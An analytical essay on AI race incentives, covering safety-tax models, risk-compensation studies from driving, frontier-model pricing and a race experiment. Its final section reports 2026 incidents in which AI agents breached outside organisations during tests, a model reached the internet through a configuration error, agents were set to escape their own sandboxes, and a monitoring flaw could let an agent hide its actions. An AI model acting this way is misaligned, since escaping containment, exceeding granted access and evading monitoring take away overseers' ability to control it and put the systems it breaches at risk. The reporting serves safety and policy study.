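Which of these two races AI more closely resembles depends on how much harder safety becomes as systems grow more capable. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) treats the safety tax as varying with capability. It measures the tax as the ratio of required safety spending to capability spending, which is narrower than the usual definition because it leaves out delay and lost performance.

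Some safety problems have a solution that people can keep using with little added burden. Builders who use fire-resistant materials can put up much larger buildings without solving the problem of fire again. Other problems continue for as long as the technology advances. In computer security, each new layer of infrastructure gives attackers new ways in, so defenders always have more work to do. Many problems are a mixture of the two. For instance, error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals, but they still make every transmission slightly less efficient.

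Cotton-Barratt expects the tax on a dangerous technology to start low, rise to a peak and then settle at some permanent level. It starts low because a weak technology can't do much harm. It is usually highest in the middle, when developers have to pay for safety research as well as the safety measures themselves. It should eventually settle because, once the technology is mature, nothing important is left to discover about making it stronger or safer.

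The height of the tax's peak probably matters most. If the tax never exceeds 0.1%, developers should pay it fairly easily, but if safety ever needs a thousand times as much spending as capability, they will need a great deal of coordination. A sudden peak is harder to manage than a gradual one, especially if capability increases in large jumps, and a long peak may leave people unwilling to keep paying. The permanent level of the tax matters too, because competition has plenty of time to reduce any safety spending that developers can avoid.

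Cotton-Barratt thinks the safety tax for AI will probably peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, meaning somewhat better than people at most mental work. If he is right, the tax will be highest at about the time when AI is doing much of the research on its successors and a small lead may be most valuable. The success of safety methods on today's systems would then be poor evidence that developers will be willing to invest in safety later.

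He also points out that safety comes in degrees. For any level of capability, one amount of spending might keep the risk below 10% and a larger amount might keep it below 1%. For a technology that engineers understand well, those amounts are usually close together, because extra safety mainly means adding backups against accidents. For AI they may be very far apart, since nobody knows how hard the problem is. A laboratory could therefore spend as much as it believes safety requires and still run a large risk.

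### Cheaper computing power

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study the same relationship in a race. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance, *p*, and safety, *s*:

$$p=B\,X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s=A\,X_s^{\alpha}\,p^{-\theta}.$$

$X_p$ and $X_s$ are the amounts of computing power spent on performance and safety, and *A*, *B*, α and β describe how productive that spending is. The important number, θ, measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. At θ = 0, a strong system is as easy to make safe as a weak one. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, and *s* is its odds of not causing a disaster.

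For two identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that a higher price for computing power makes a disaster less likely if and only if

$$\theta>\frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

Doubling everything a developer buys multiplies its safety by $2^{\alpha-\theta\beta}$. When θ is above α/β, this factor is less than 1, so a developer with twice the resources, divided in the same way, builds a more dangerous system.

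To keep *s* constant as performance spending grows, a developer has to keep the ratio of safety spending to performance spending, $X_s/X_p$, proportional to $X_p^{\theta\beta/\alpha-1}$. In Cotton-Barratt's terms, this ratio is the safety tax, and it rises with capability exactly when θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5. If θ is 1.5, a developer that spends ten times as much on performance needs to spend about 32 times as much on safety, so the tax more than triples. If θ is 0.5, the developer needs to spend only about three times as much on safety, and the tax falls by about two-thirds.

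If AI's safety tax rises to a peak and then falls, as Cotton-Barratt expects, cheaper computing power should therefore make a race more dangerous before the peak and less dangerous after it. This is an extrapolation, since Jensen and colleagues hold θ constant, but it suggests that a policy of making chips expensive might need to be temporary.

The tax could also be negative, if customers buy only systems that are safe as well as powerful. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they crashed often. They also cite a 2022 study by Bai and colleagues, which found that language models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improved similarly as they got larger. This is mildly encouraging, but the models were far weaker than current ones, and declining to give harmful answers is a much easier form of safety than staying under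 human control while acting alone. Also, while customers pay for reliability they can notice, they may pay very little to reduce a small chance of a disaster that would mostly harm other people.

### Choosing whom to subsidise

Governments could try to lower the safety tax by paying part of it. Eyal and Arbel (2025), in *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, argue that investment in safety is tiny compared with investment in capability, and that tax policy could be a powerful tool for developing safer systems. In the example with two equal developers, a tax break that halved the price of safety work would lower the chance of disaster from 28% to 20%.

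Providing cheap computing power is riskier, because the developer decides how to use it. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can bring the chance of disaster as close to zero as the government likes. The rival becomes practically unable to compete, so the subsidised developer can stop worrying about performance and spend its resources on safety. But a smaller subsidy can increase the danger. The result also assumes that the prize for winning doesn't grow with the system's capability. A winner that valued capability for its own sake might keep spending resources on performance.

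When the safety tax is steep, a moderate subsidy does less harm if it goes to the developer that is better at producing performance, because a wider lead relieves the pressure on that developer. When the tax is low and either developer can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidise the less productive one, because both are willing to invest in safety and a wider gap would push the one behind to neglect it. In simulations with half-price computing power and a very steep tax, the safest policy was to subsidise neither developer.

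Jensen and colleagues find that, if only the winner can cause a disaster, a government should favour a developer that thinks safety is difficult over one that thinks it is trivially easy. But if one developer is only somewhat more careful than the other, helping it can backfire, because the less careful rival may respond by taking more risks. When the developers differ in how much they would lose in a disaster, it is often better to subsidise the one with less to lose, since its rival will not sacrifice as much safety to keep up. These findings come from solving the model numerically at many chosen settings, not from mathematical proofs, so they are more useful as warnings than as a guide to which laboratory to fund.

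### When obedience sells

Some people who worry about AI object to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Systems that do this are better products, so the research makes them easier to sell, and the profits pay for more powerful ones. But even a perfectly controlled system could help its user design a pathogen. On this view, the main danger is the power that advanced AI gives its users, and alignment research makes that power arrive sooner.

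The single-developer model can represent this with two separate dangers. The chance of losing control is *C*/*S*, the chance of catastrophic misuse is *C*/4, and the total risk is, for simplicity, their sum. Alignment research raises *S* but doesn't change the chance of misuse.

| Returns to capability | Quality of control methods (*S*) | Loss of control | Misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 4 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
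| Steady | 12 | 12.5% | 37.5% | 50% |
| Level off | 4 | 18% | 18% | 37% |
| Level off | 12 | 8% | 25% | 33% |

Better control methods lower the risk of losing control, but the developer then builds a stronger system, which raises the risk of misuse. This happens even when returns level off, although the total risk falls a little. The numbers also depend on the developer giving misuse as much weight as loss of control. A developer that expected other people to suffer the harm from misuse would build an even stronger system.

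Alignment researchers have two good replies. The first is that an AI that reliably follows instructions can refuse to help with weapons and can help detect and treat new diseases, so better control may reduce misuse too. This reply is weaker if users can easily remove the safeguards or if some developers never install them. The second is that competing laboratories will build powerful systems whether or not they can control them. If they are already moving as fast as they can, alignment research does little to make their systems more powerful and mostly lowers the risk.

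The objection therefore applies mainly to methods that make an unreliable system reliable enough to sell at a profit. It hardly applies to measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, which make misuse harder without making AI systems more attractive to customers.

### Seat belts, airbags and racing cars

Researchers have measured risk compensation most often on the road, and the American safety rules of the 1960s were the first major test. *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975) reported evidence broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking by drivers after the rules came in. Peltzman became famous for a stronger claim. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977), which disputed his analysis, describes him as concluding that extra deaths among people outside the cars cancelled out the lives saved inside them.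 If Peltzman was right, drivers kept the benefits of safer cars and passed the danger to pedestrians and cyclists. An AI developer might do the same with a safety method that mainly protected the developer.

Later research has mostly found a smaller offset. Crandall and Graham (1984) found in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* that drivers compensated to some extent, but the engineering benefits of the safety devices appeared to be much larger than the effect of this response. Cohen and Einav (2003) found in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* that seat belts saved fewer lives than the American road safety agency had estimated, but found no significant evidence of compensating behaviour.

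*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2023) reproduced Cohen and Einav's estimate that seatbelt laws reduced deaths among vehicle occupants by 4 to 6%, then added 22 years of data. According to FORRT's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, the updated estimate is a 5 to 9% reduction for laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt.

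Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, think the offset is much larger than most safety researchers recognise. Crash tests and studies of accident reports suggest that seat belts cut deaths by 40 to 60%, while studies of whole states find about 10%. Maheshri and Winston think the estimates differ because the higher ones ignore that cautious drivers are more likely to wear belts and that belted drivers may take more risks. They also note that belt use rose from about 70% to 92% between 2000 and 2023, while road deaths fell by only about 2%. If belts cut each wearer's risk by 45% and nothing else changed, deaths should have fallen by about 14%.

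But some of the gap exists because a law affects only the people who start wearing belts in response to it. If it raised belt use from 50% to 70%, a belt that was 45% effective would reduce deaths by only about 12%, even if nobody drove differently. Many other influences on road deaths also changed between 2000 and 2023, as Maheshri and Winston accept. Their figures make a partial offset plausible, but they don't show how large it is.

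The best evidence that ordinary drivers fully offset safety improvements comes from airbags and antilock brakes. Engineers expected early airbags to reduce the chance of injury by 20% and the chance of death by up to 40%. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State between 1992 and 1996, including 271 who switched to a car with airbags and 270 who switched to one with antilock brakes. Cautious drivers were more likely to buy both devices, yet neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. Winston and colleagues infer that drivers used the added safety to travel faster.

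However, they had no good record of how fast people drove, so they had to infer the change in behaviour from the accidents. Only 32 of the 646 accidents in their original sample involved a possible or evident injury, and the other 614 caused only property damage. With so few injuries, a study could easily miss a 20% reduction, so the finding is compatible with either a full offset or a fairly modest one.

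Racing drivers seem to compensate more. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* reports that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. This fits the model, because ε is much higher on a racetrack. Driving a little faster may win a race, but it saves a commuter only a few minutes. Laboratories competing to release the best AI model are probably more like racing drivers, but that is an analogy, and nobody has measured how much of a safety improvement they offset by taking more risk.

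Even in racing, extra risk-taking doesn't always cancel the benefit of safety equipment. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* quotes a 2010 study by Pope and Tollison of NASCAR, the American stock-car series. After NASCAR required drivers to wear a head-and-neck restraint, accidents per race increased, but serious driver injuries almost disappeared. The restraint protected drivers during a crash, so they could crash more often and still be safer. Similarly, AI developers could take more risks and still leave people safer if their methods limited the damage after a failure, for example by containing a system that had begun to misbehave. If a method only makes failure less likely, its benefit disappears once a developer pushes capability far enough to bring back the old failure rate.

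## How much the next gain in capability is worth

Developers are more likely to give up a safety improvement for extra capability if the extra capability earns them a lot. The public prices that companies now charge for access to AI models give some evidence of how much extra capability earns, but nearly all of that evidence comes from ordinary commercial use.

### The premium for the best system

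The relevant quantity is how much more buyers pay for the best system than they would for one slightly behind. Revenue is easier to find but can be misleading. Suppose a laboratory has a million customers who pay $20 a month for the best model and would pay only $10 if it fell slightly behind a rival's. A few years later it has ten million customers, who still pay $20 but would now pay $16 if the model fell slightly behind. Revenue has grown tenfold, but the part that depends on having the best model has grown only fourfold, from $10 million to $40 million a month, so its share of revenue has fallen from half to a fifth.

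The percentage gain matters more than the dollar gain because the laboratory would lose everything in a catastrophe. Leaving costs aside, the laboratory would at first accept up to a 50% chance of catastrophe to have the best model. Later it would accept only up to 20%, because the percentage gain, *g*, fell from 100% to 25% while the business grew.

### More sales, shorter leads

Total spending on AI has grown. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) estimates that use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models, rose from 0.53 trillion tokens a week in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Tokens are the fragments of text by which companies measure and bill use. The quarterly revenue of Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026. *The Emerging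 Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) cites a Menlo Ventures estimate that businesses' spending on direct access to models rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025.

None of these figures measures the premium for the best model. On OpenRouter, closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) from the four leading American labs processed nearly 40 times as many tokens in July 2026 as in January 2025, but their share of the total fell from 64% to 23%. Most of OpenRouter's growth came from people finding more uses for AI, and they used other suppliers for many of these.

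Current sales can also understate what a developer hopes to gain. In July 2026, the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI was reportedly seeking a stock-market listing at about $30 billion, roughly 100 times its annual recurring revenue of $300 million. Investors who pay that much are paying mostly for what its later models might earn.

The best AI models now hold their lead for less time. Demirer and colleagues find that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each held the top score for roughly a year, but that since April 2024 new models have taken the lead more often, usually by smaller margins. The ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had all come out since February of that year. Kimi K3 ranked third on a leading capability index when Moonshot released it in July 2026, and within days Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which took first place.

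Shorter leads make each win worth less, but a developer that has to win the lead six times a year has six occasions to cut corners. Smaller steps may also carry less hazard. More frequent changes of leader therefore don't by themselves show that the incentive to build riskier systems is shrinking.

### The price of yesterday's best

The price of any fixed level of capability has fallen sharply. Demirer and colleagues find that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds the same pace for higher-performance models, almost 32-fold a year, but only about 1.7-fold a year for the weakest. Those rates halve the price about every two and a half months and every 16 months, respectively. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* reports a slower decline for GPT-4-class capability, around 90% in the first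 16 months after release.

The price of a model depends on competition and running costs as well as usefulness, so a fall in price doesn't show that people no longer value capability very much. A model that drafts contracts is just as useful after five rivals have matched it, but its owner can no longer charge much for it.

Buyers also spent most of the savings on better models. During 2025 the average price on OpenRouter stayed near $1 per million tokens sent to models and moved between about $2 and $4 per million tokens received. Over the same year, the capability of the model behind the median token rose from 30 to 44 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from several tests.

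The price of the most capable models has fallen much more slowly than the price of matching older models. In January 2025, OpenAI's o1-preview cost $60 per million output tokens. By November 2026, the OpenAI and Anthropic flagships, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, each cost $40, a third less, according to Willison (2026), who tracks model prices on his blog. The price of completing a task may have changed by a different amount, because models vary widely in how many tokens they use.

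These figures mean that a developer loses revenue if it doesn't improve its systems, so the next step can be worth some danger even if it only keeps revenue steady. Falling prices therefore fit the view that developers have about as much reason to advance after each round of improvements as before it, at least while their rivals keep advancing.

### What a few extra points cost

Demirer and colleagues compared the prices and capabilities of 152 models. Each extra point on the Intelligence Index was associated with a price about 3.9% higher, so ten points were associated with a price nearly 50% higher. Adjusting for other model features gave figures between 2.9% and 5.2% per point. If the gain from capability neither shrank nor grew, one would expect a constant percentage per point.

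This is only weak support for a constant gain. Capability alone explained only 10% of the variation in price, and models with similar scores differed in price by up to 100 times. A point near the top of the index may also be a larger or smaller advance than one near the bottom. And a higher price isn't all profit. *The Price of Progress* finds that, on some benchmarks, a significant part of the apparent progress came from using more expensive models.

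Whether a model is open or closed makes a much bigger difference to its price. Demirer and colleagues found that models with openly available weights were about 87% cheaper than closed models with the same score. Taboga cites a study of use between May and September 2025, when closed models handled about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter. They averaged $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models, which reached about 90% of the closed models' performance.

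Taboga thinks customers who paid eight times as much were paying partly for the last tenth of performance, and partly for reliability, for products that fitted into their existing systems, and to avoid the trouble of switching. A laboratory can keep the revenue from these other benefits without building a more capable model, but it can also lose that revenue to a cheaper competitor. One start-up, Lindy, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

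By autumn 2026, scores and prices at the frontier had little to do with each other. The table uses figures that Willison collected. The last column is what Artificial Analysis paid to run its whole set of tests, which takes account of how many tokens each model uses. (The scores come from a later version of the index and run lower than those of 2025.)

| Model | Index score | Price per million output tokens | Cost of running the tests |
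|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | $20 | $8,708 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53 | $50 | $13,129 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | $50 | $5,324 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | $10 (due to double in December) | $2,407 |

Fable 5.1 cost more than five times as much to run as Argon and got the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had promised to publish, scored 55 at $10 per million tokens. Anyone buying Fable 5.1 at these prices must want something the index doesn't measure, or be reluctant to switch.

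Many people evidently decide they don't need the most expensive model. Willison quotes the developer Drew Breunig, who called the first Fable model incredible but found that cheaper ones were good enough for most of the code his team needed. The team began to think about which model to use for which work. This is one developer's account, but wider data are consistent with it. In December 2025, 90% of the tokens on OpenRouter came from models that scored about 60 or less, when the best model scored over 70. Demirer and colleagues report that use on Microsoft's Azure service, whose customers probably include more large companies than OpenRouter's, wasn't concentrated on frontier models either.

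How much capability people buy depends on the task. The models people used scored an average of 51 for programming, 47 for science and 32 for translation. Translation users paid $0.17 per million tokens sent, while people trying to improve websites' search rankings paid $1.40. Legal users paid only $0.16, so people do not always use the most expensive models for important work.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, finds that businesses with critical tasks will pay high prices while hobbyists look for cheap models. The Toulouse economists' model likewise predicts that low-value users will move to cheap open models and high-value users will stay with premium ones. If so, the premium can disappear for most customers, but the few who still pay it might bring in enough revenue to fund the next frontier model.

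### What buyers do when prices change

Economists can learn more about the premium by watching buyers switch. They usually report an elasticity, the percentage by which use changes when a price rises by 1%.

Demirer and colleagues used daily data to compare companies that host the same open model. A host that charged 1% more than others on the same day had about 1.11% less use. Because the model is the same, this result measures how readily customers switch hosts, not how much they would pay for a better model. Demand for AI as a whole should respond less to price, because most of the customers that a more expensive host lost moved to another host rather than stop using the model.

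*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026) comes closer to the question by estimating how buyers switch between models. Lisk followed 53 models for 27 weeks, from August 2025 to February 2026. Individual models' posted prices rarely changed, so he grouped the models into 20 products, such as one company's flagships, whose average prices did change. He adjusted for quality using scores from people who compared models' answers. He used changes in the number and quality of competing products to separate the effect of price on popularity from the effect of popularity on price.

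He found that a 10% rise in a product's price cut its use by about 7.8%. Use of another product of the same kind, open or closed, rose by about 1.3% on average, while use of a product of the other kind rose by less than 0.1%. Buyers were about 15 times as responsive to price within each group as between the groups (95% confidence interval 10 to 49). A company selling a closed flagship faced more competition from another closed flagship than from a much cheaper open model. But closed models' share on OpenRouter had dropped sharply by July 2026, so this separation may not have lasted.

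An elasticity below one is odd because it means a seller could raise its price and earn more while serving fewer tokens. Perhaps developers charge less than they could in order to attract users, as the Toulouse economists suggest, in which case today's prices understate the premium. Or the estimate may be too low. Lisk had to assume the size of the market outside OpenRouter, and assuming a smaller one changes his answer from a 7.8% fall in use to an 11% fall, though it barely changes the contrast between open and closed models.

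OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* gives more direct evidence. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI discounted GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, which are smaller and cheaper than its model Sol, for 19 days. For most of that time, Terra cost 60% less and Luna 90% less. Use of Terra rose 5.6-fold and use of Luna 13.8-fold, while use of Sol, which stayed at full price, rose by about 10%.

Sol's users mostly stayed with it even when the two related models became far cheaper. But when Sol got its own 50% discount three days later, its use jumped at once. Some buyers valued the better model enough to pay full price, and many others wanted it only at a lower price. OpenRouter earns fees on what it sells. All three models had also launched on July 9, so their use might have grown without the discounts, though such growth would not easily explain why Sol's sales stayed flat during the first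 discount.

About three-quarters of the market share that Terra and Luna gained came from other companies' models. New releases seem to take less from rivals. Demirer and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost one for one and had little effect on the leading OpenAI and Google models. Claude 4 Sonnet then took over much of the use of 3.7 at nearly the same price. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but well short of the frontier, seemed to bring in new use. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* also reports that demand for a new model rarely comes from a rival's customers.

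At first, a more capable model may mainly give a developer's existing customers something better for the same money. Comparing use in the weeks before and after the release could understate its value to the developer, which might have lost those customers over the following year if it had released nothing.

### What a laboratory loses when a rival catches up

Share prices give a rough idea of that loss. Before Kimi K3 appeared, the Chinese laboratory Zhipu AI had the highest-scoring open model. Its shares fell 35% between the close of trading on July 15, 2026 and the close on July 17, and shares of MiniMax, another Chinese laboratory, fell 17%. Over the same period, contracts tied to the future share prices of OpenAI and Anthropic fell 5.0% and 1.8%.

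If Zhipu's entire fall in value came from losing its place, its shareholders would have gained on average from a step that kept the place, even if that step carried a hazard of up to 35%. For OpenAI, the limit would be 5%. These estimates are unreliable because chip shares were also falling and the war between the United States and Iran had flared up again. Taboga does not attribute the falls to the release alone.

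Taboga suggests that companies with loyal users, their own applications and plenty of computing power have less to lose when a competitor matches their model. Alibaba and Tencent, which run large AI laboratories inside much bigger businesses, lost only about 1%. If he is right, the commercial pressure to take a risky step may be greatest for a laboratory near the frontier that has little to sell except its model.

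### Gains that current sales don't reveal

*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) assumes that each potential buyer has a minimum quality and pays nothing for a model below it. The value of the next gain then depends on how many buyers have a minimum just above today's level. Current sales don't show that number, because they include only buyers whose minimum has already been met.

Small improvements in reliability add up over long tasks. Suppose a job has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the job 37% of the time. At 99.9% it finishes 90% of the time, which may make it worth buying for the first time. At 99.99% it finishes 99% of the time, a much smaller improvement. But on a job with 10,000 steps, going from 99.9% to 99.99% raises the chance of finishing from almost nothing to 37%. The returns to reliability can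 therefore level off on every task that people now use AI for, then increase again on longer ones.

Some of the return on the best model also doesn't show up in its price. On July 30, 2026, OpenAI cut the prices of two weaker models, Luna by 80% and Terra by 20%. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (Willison, 2026) reports that the company credited its stronger model, Sol, with making the cuts possible by finding ways to run the models more efficiently. A laboratory that uses its best model to build the next one gains in a similar way, and the market data don't capture any of that gain.

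Governments and scientific users may value capability differently from OpenRouter's customers, which are mostly young companies building apps. About half of recent use on OpenRouter is programming. A defence ministry would buy mainly to stay ahead of a rival. Scientific users already choose stronger models than most people do, and may keep benefiting from new ones after office workers have stopped noticing the difference. No public market shows how much extra either group would pay for a more capable model.

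The largest gap in the evidence is how much more a riskier system would earn than a safer one of the same generation. The price data compare stronger models with weaker ones, and most of the gains customers have bought so far did not require anyone to accept a noticeable chance of catastrophe. A developer deciding whether to release a much more autonomous system needs to know the difference in earnings. It could be far larger than the few percent more that buyers pay for an extra point on an index, or close to nothing.

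### More warheads, fewer megatons

The returns to one kind of capability can level off while the competition continues. The total explosive yield of the American nuclear arsenal rose from 10 megatons (millions of tons of TNT) in 1950 to 20,491 in 1960, then fell to 10,948 in 1961 (US Department of Energy, 1993). The number of warheads rose from 18,638 to 22,229 between 1960 and 1961, so the average yield per warhead, which had been 3.2 megatons in 1957, fell from 1.1 megatons to 0.5.

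The United States kept adding warheads for several more years, until the stockpile peaked at 31,255 in 1967, according to NNSA, the American agency responsible for it. *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (National Academy of Sciences, 1997) describes a steady decline in the stockpile's total yield from the mid-1960s. That yield stayed well below the Soviet total, which the United States accepted while continuing to compete.

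Greater accuracy is the usual explanation. The distance at which a blast destroys a given target grows only with the cube root of the yield, so doubling the yield extends that distance by about 26%. A warhead that lands half as far from its target needs only an eighth of the yield to destroy it. Extra yield therefore had steeply diminishing returns, and better guidance was often a more effective way to threaten a target.

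Accuracy explains the long decline better than it explains the sudden drop in 1961. The United States retired 1,571 warheads that year and built 5,162. If the yields of the other warheads didn't change, the retired ones must have averaged at least six megatons each. The country evidently retired a batch of very large bombs, but the table does not give the reason.

AI developers could make a similar change. If higher benchmark scores stopped earning a premium, laboratories might compete on price, speed or how long a system can work without supervision, and longer unsupervised work could be more dangerous than a higher score. The United States still had 3,748 nuclear warheads in 2023, though that was 88% fewer than at the peak. Keeping an old weapon is also a different decision from building a more dangerous new one. The stockpile figures show that governments still wanted nuclear weapons after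 extra yield had lost much of its value, but not how large a chance of destroying themselves they would have accepted to get the next one.

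## How people and laboratories behave when the danger becomes visible

How developers behave once they can see the danger is better evidence than sales figures or stockpiles of how much risk they will accept for their next advance. If the incentive to build riskier systems is shrinking, we would expect developers to slow down more as the danger grows, and to stay slow. If it is staying about the same, they would stop to fix faults and then continue as before. If it is growing, they would tolerate less delay with each generation of systems and loosen any promises that required delay.

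### An experimental race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid people to race online in pairs, with each person playing a company. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved a player forward one and a half. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. An Unsafe choice also earned 1.4 points more in that round than a Safe one, whatever the rival did.

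Only the winner faced any danger, or both players if they tied. A setback could wipe out everything they had earned in the race, with probability

$$q=p_{\max}\,\frac{n_U}{T},$$

where $n_U$ is the number of Unsafe choices the player made, *T* is the number of rounds, and $p_{\max}$ is a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the participant's group.

At the two higher risks, each pair had a good reason to be careful. Over an average game of nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. The last column of the table shows their expected earnings if both always chose Unsafe. But a single Unsafe choice was enough to win the whole prize from a rival who always chose Safe, and was worth nearly 100 points on average even at the highest risk.

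| Maximum risk | Participants | Share of choices that were Unsafe | Risk to a winner who chose Unsafe that often | Expected points if both always choose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 6% | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 33% | 27 |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 51% | 7 |

Fernández Domingos and Han had registered a prediction that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. The analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 participants, from the second round onwards. The risk people took in a separate choice between gambles didn't predict their behaviour in the race.

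People in the 10% group chose Unsafe about eight percentage points more often, although one caption in the paper gives the opposite direction. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fernández Domingos and Han added the group after seeing the first results and the difference is barely statistically significant. The group was also 69% South African, compared with 23% and 43% for the other two. The difference is no longer significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

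The lack of a drop in unsafe choices between maximum risks of 60% and 90% is more surprising. Fernández Domingos and Han also analysed a simplified game with four strategies. Two always choose Safe or always choose Unsafe, and the other two start with Safe or Unsafe and then copy the rival's last choice. In equilibrium, everyone chooses Unsafe at a maximum risk of 10% or 60%, and everyone chooses Safe at 90%. Participants were more careful than in equilibrium at 10% and 60%, and much more reckless at 90%. Even when people can see the exact risk on their screens, they may respond to it far less than the rational developers in a model would.

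### Reacting to a rival

Participants seemed to respond more to each other than to the maximum risk. After a rival chose Unsafe, a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round were about 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%. This is consistent with risk-taking spreading through a race because nobody wants to be the only careful competitor.

However, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for this pattern after their original predictions had failed, and they warn that it doesn't establish cause and effect. When they accounted for differences in how reckless each pair was overall, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, just short of statistical significance. Part of the pattern may therefore come from pairs who were reckless throughout.

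The evidence about falling behind is even weaker, despite the paper's title. Being one step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, but only after a round in which both players had chosen Safe. That result was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed analyses. After both had chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

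The game's rules could also explain any effect of falling behind. A player who lost the race faced no setback, so someone who expected to lose could choose Unsafe and collect the extra 1.4 points at no risk. Some of those players may have chosen it for the points, not out of fear of defeat. A laboratory losing an AI race does face a risk, because a catastrophe caused by its own system would destroy it too.

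### What the experiment leaves out

Participants could earn at most £5 on top of a fixed £2, and a setback cost them about as much as a cup of coffee. People might be far more careful if their lives or a trillion-dollar company were at stake, or more reckless if they had spent ten years trying to win.

A bigger difference is that the risk in the experiment was private. A participant who always chose Safe faced no risk, whatever the rival did. In a race with a shared danger, a careful developer can still die in somebody else's accident. This makes an agreement to be careful more valuable and being careful alone less valuable, and the experiment can't show how these two effects would balance.

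The prize was also fixed, so comparing the groups shows how people respond to more danger, but not how they respond when the prize grows too. The experiment is modest evidence that visible danger alone is not enough to make competitors careful, but it doesn't show whether progress strengthens or weakens the incentive to take risks.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber-security test broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it responded by pausing some reinforcement learning, training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The pause lasted two weeks and covered models that OpenAI was preparing to deploy. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28.

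Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during tests. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted outside cyber-security evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped again in September, after one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Reuters reported the same month that the company had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

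| Developer | What it held back | For how long | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks in August | Break-in at Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks in summer | Breaches of three organisations |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days from September 20 | A model reached the internet |
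| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Dropped from its October plans | Poor results in internal tests |
| Anthropic | Main training of its next flagship | At least six weeks from November | No incident, by its own account |

The September pause produced security work as well as good publicity. OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of their own restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much of the web relies on. OpenAI says it fixed what the agents found and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before it resumed training on October 1.

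In a separate review earlier in the year, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that an agent could have used to hide hundreds of its actions from monitoring. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes.

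OpenAI did not announce the restart until October 23, so a rival relying on its public statements would have believed for 22 days that the company was still paused, twice the length of the pause itself. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, delays like this make it harder for competitors to hold back together.

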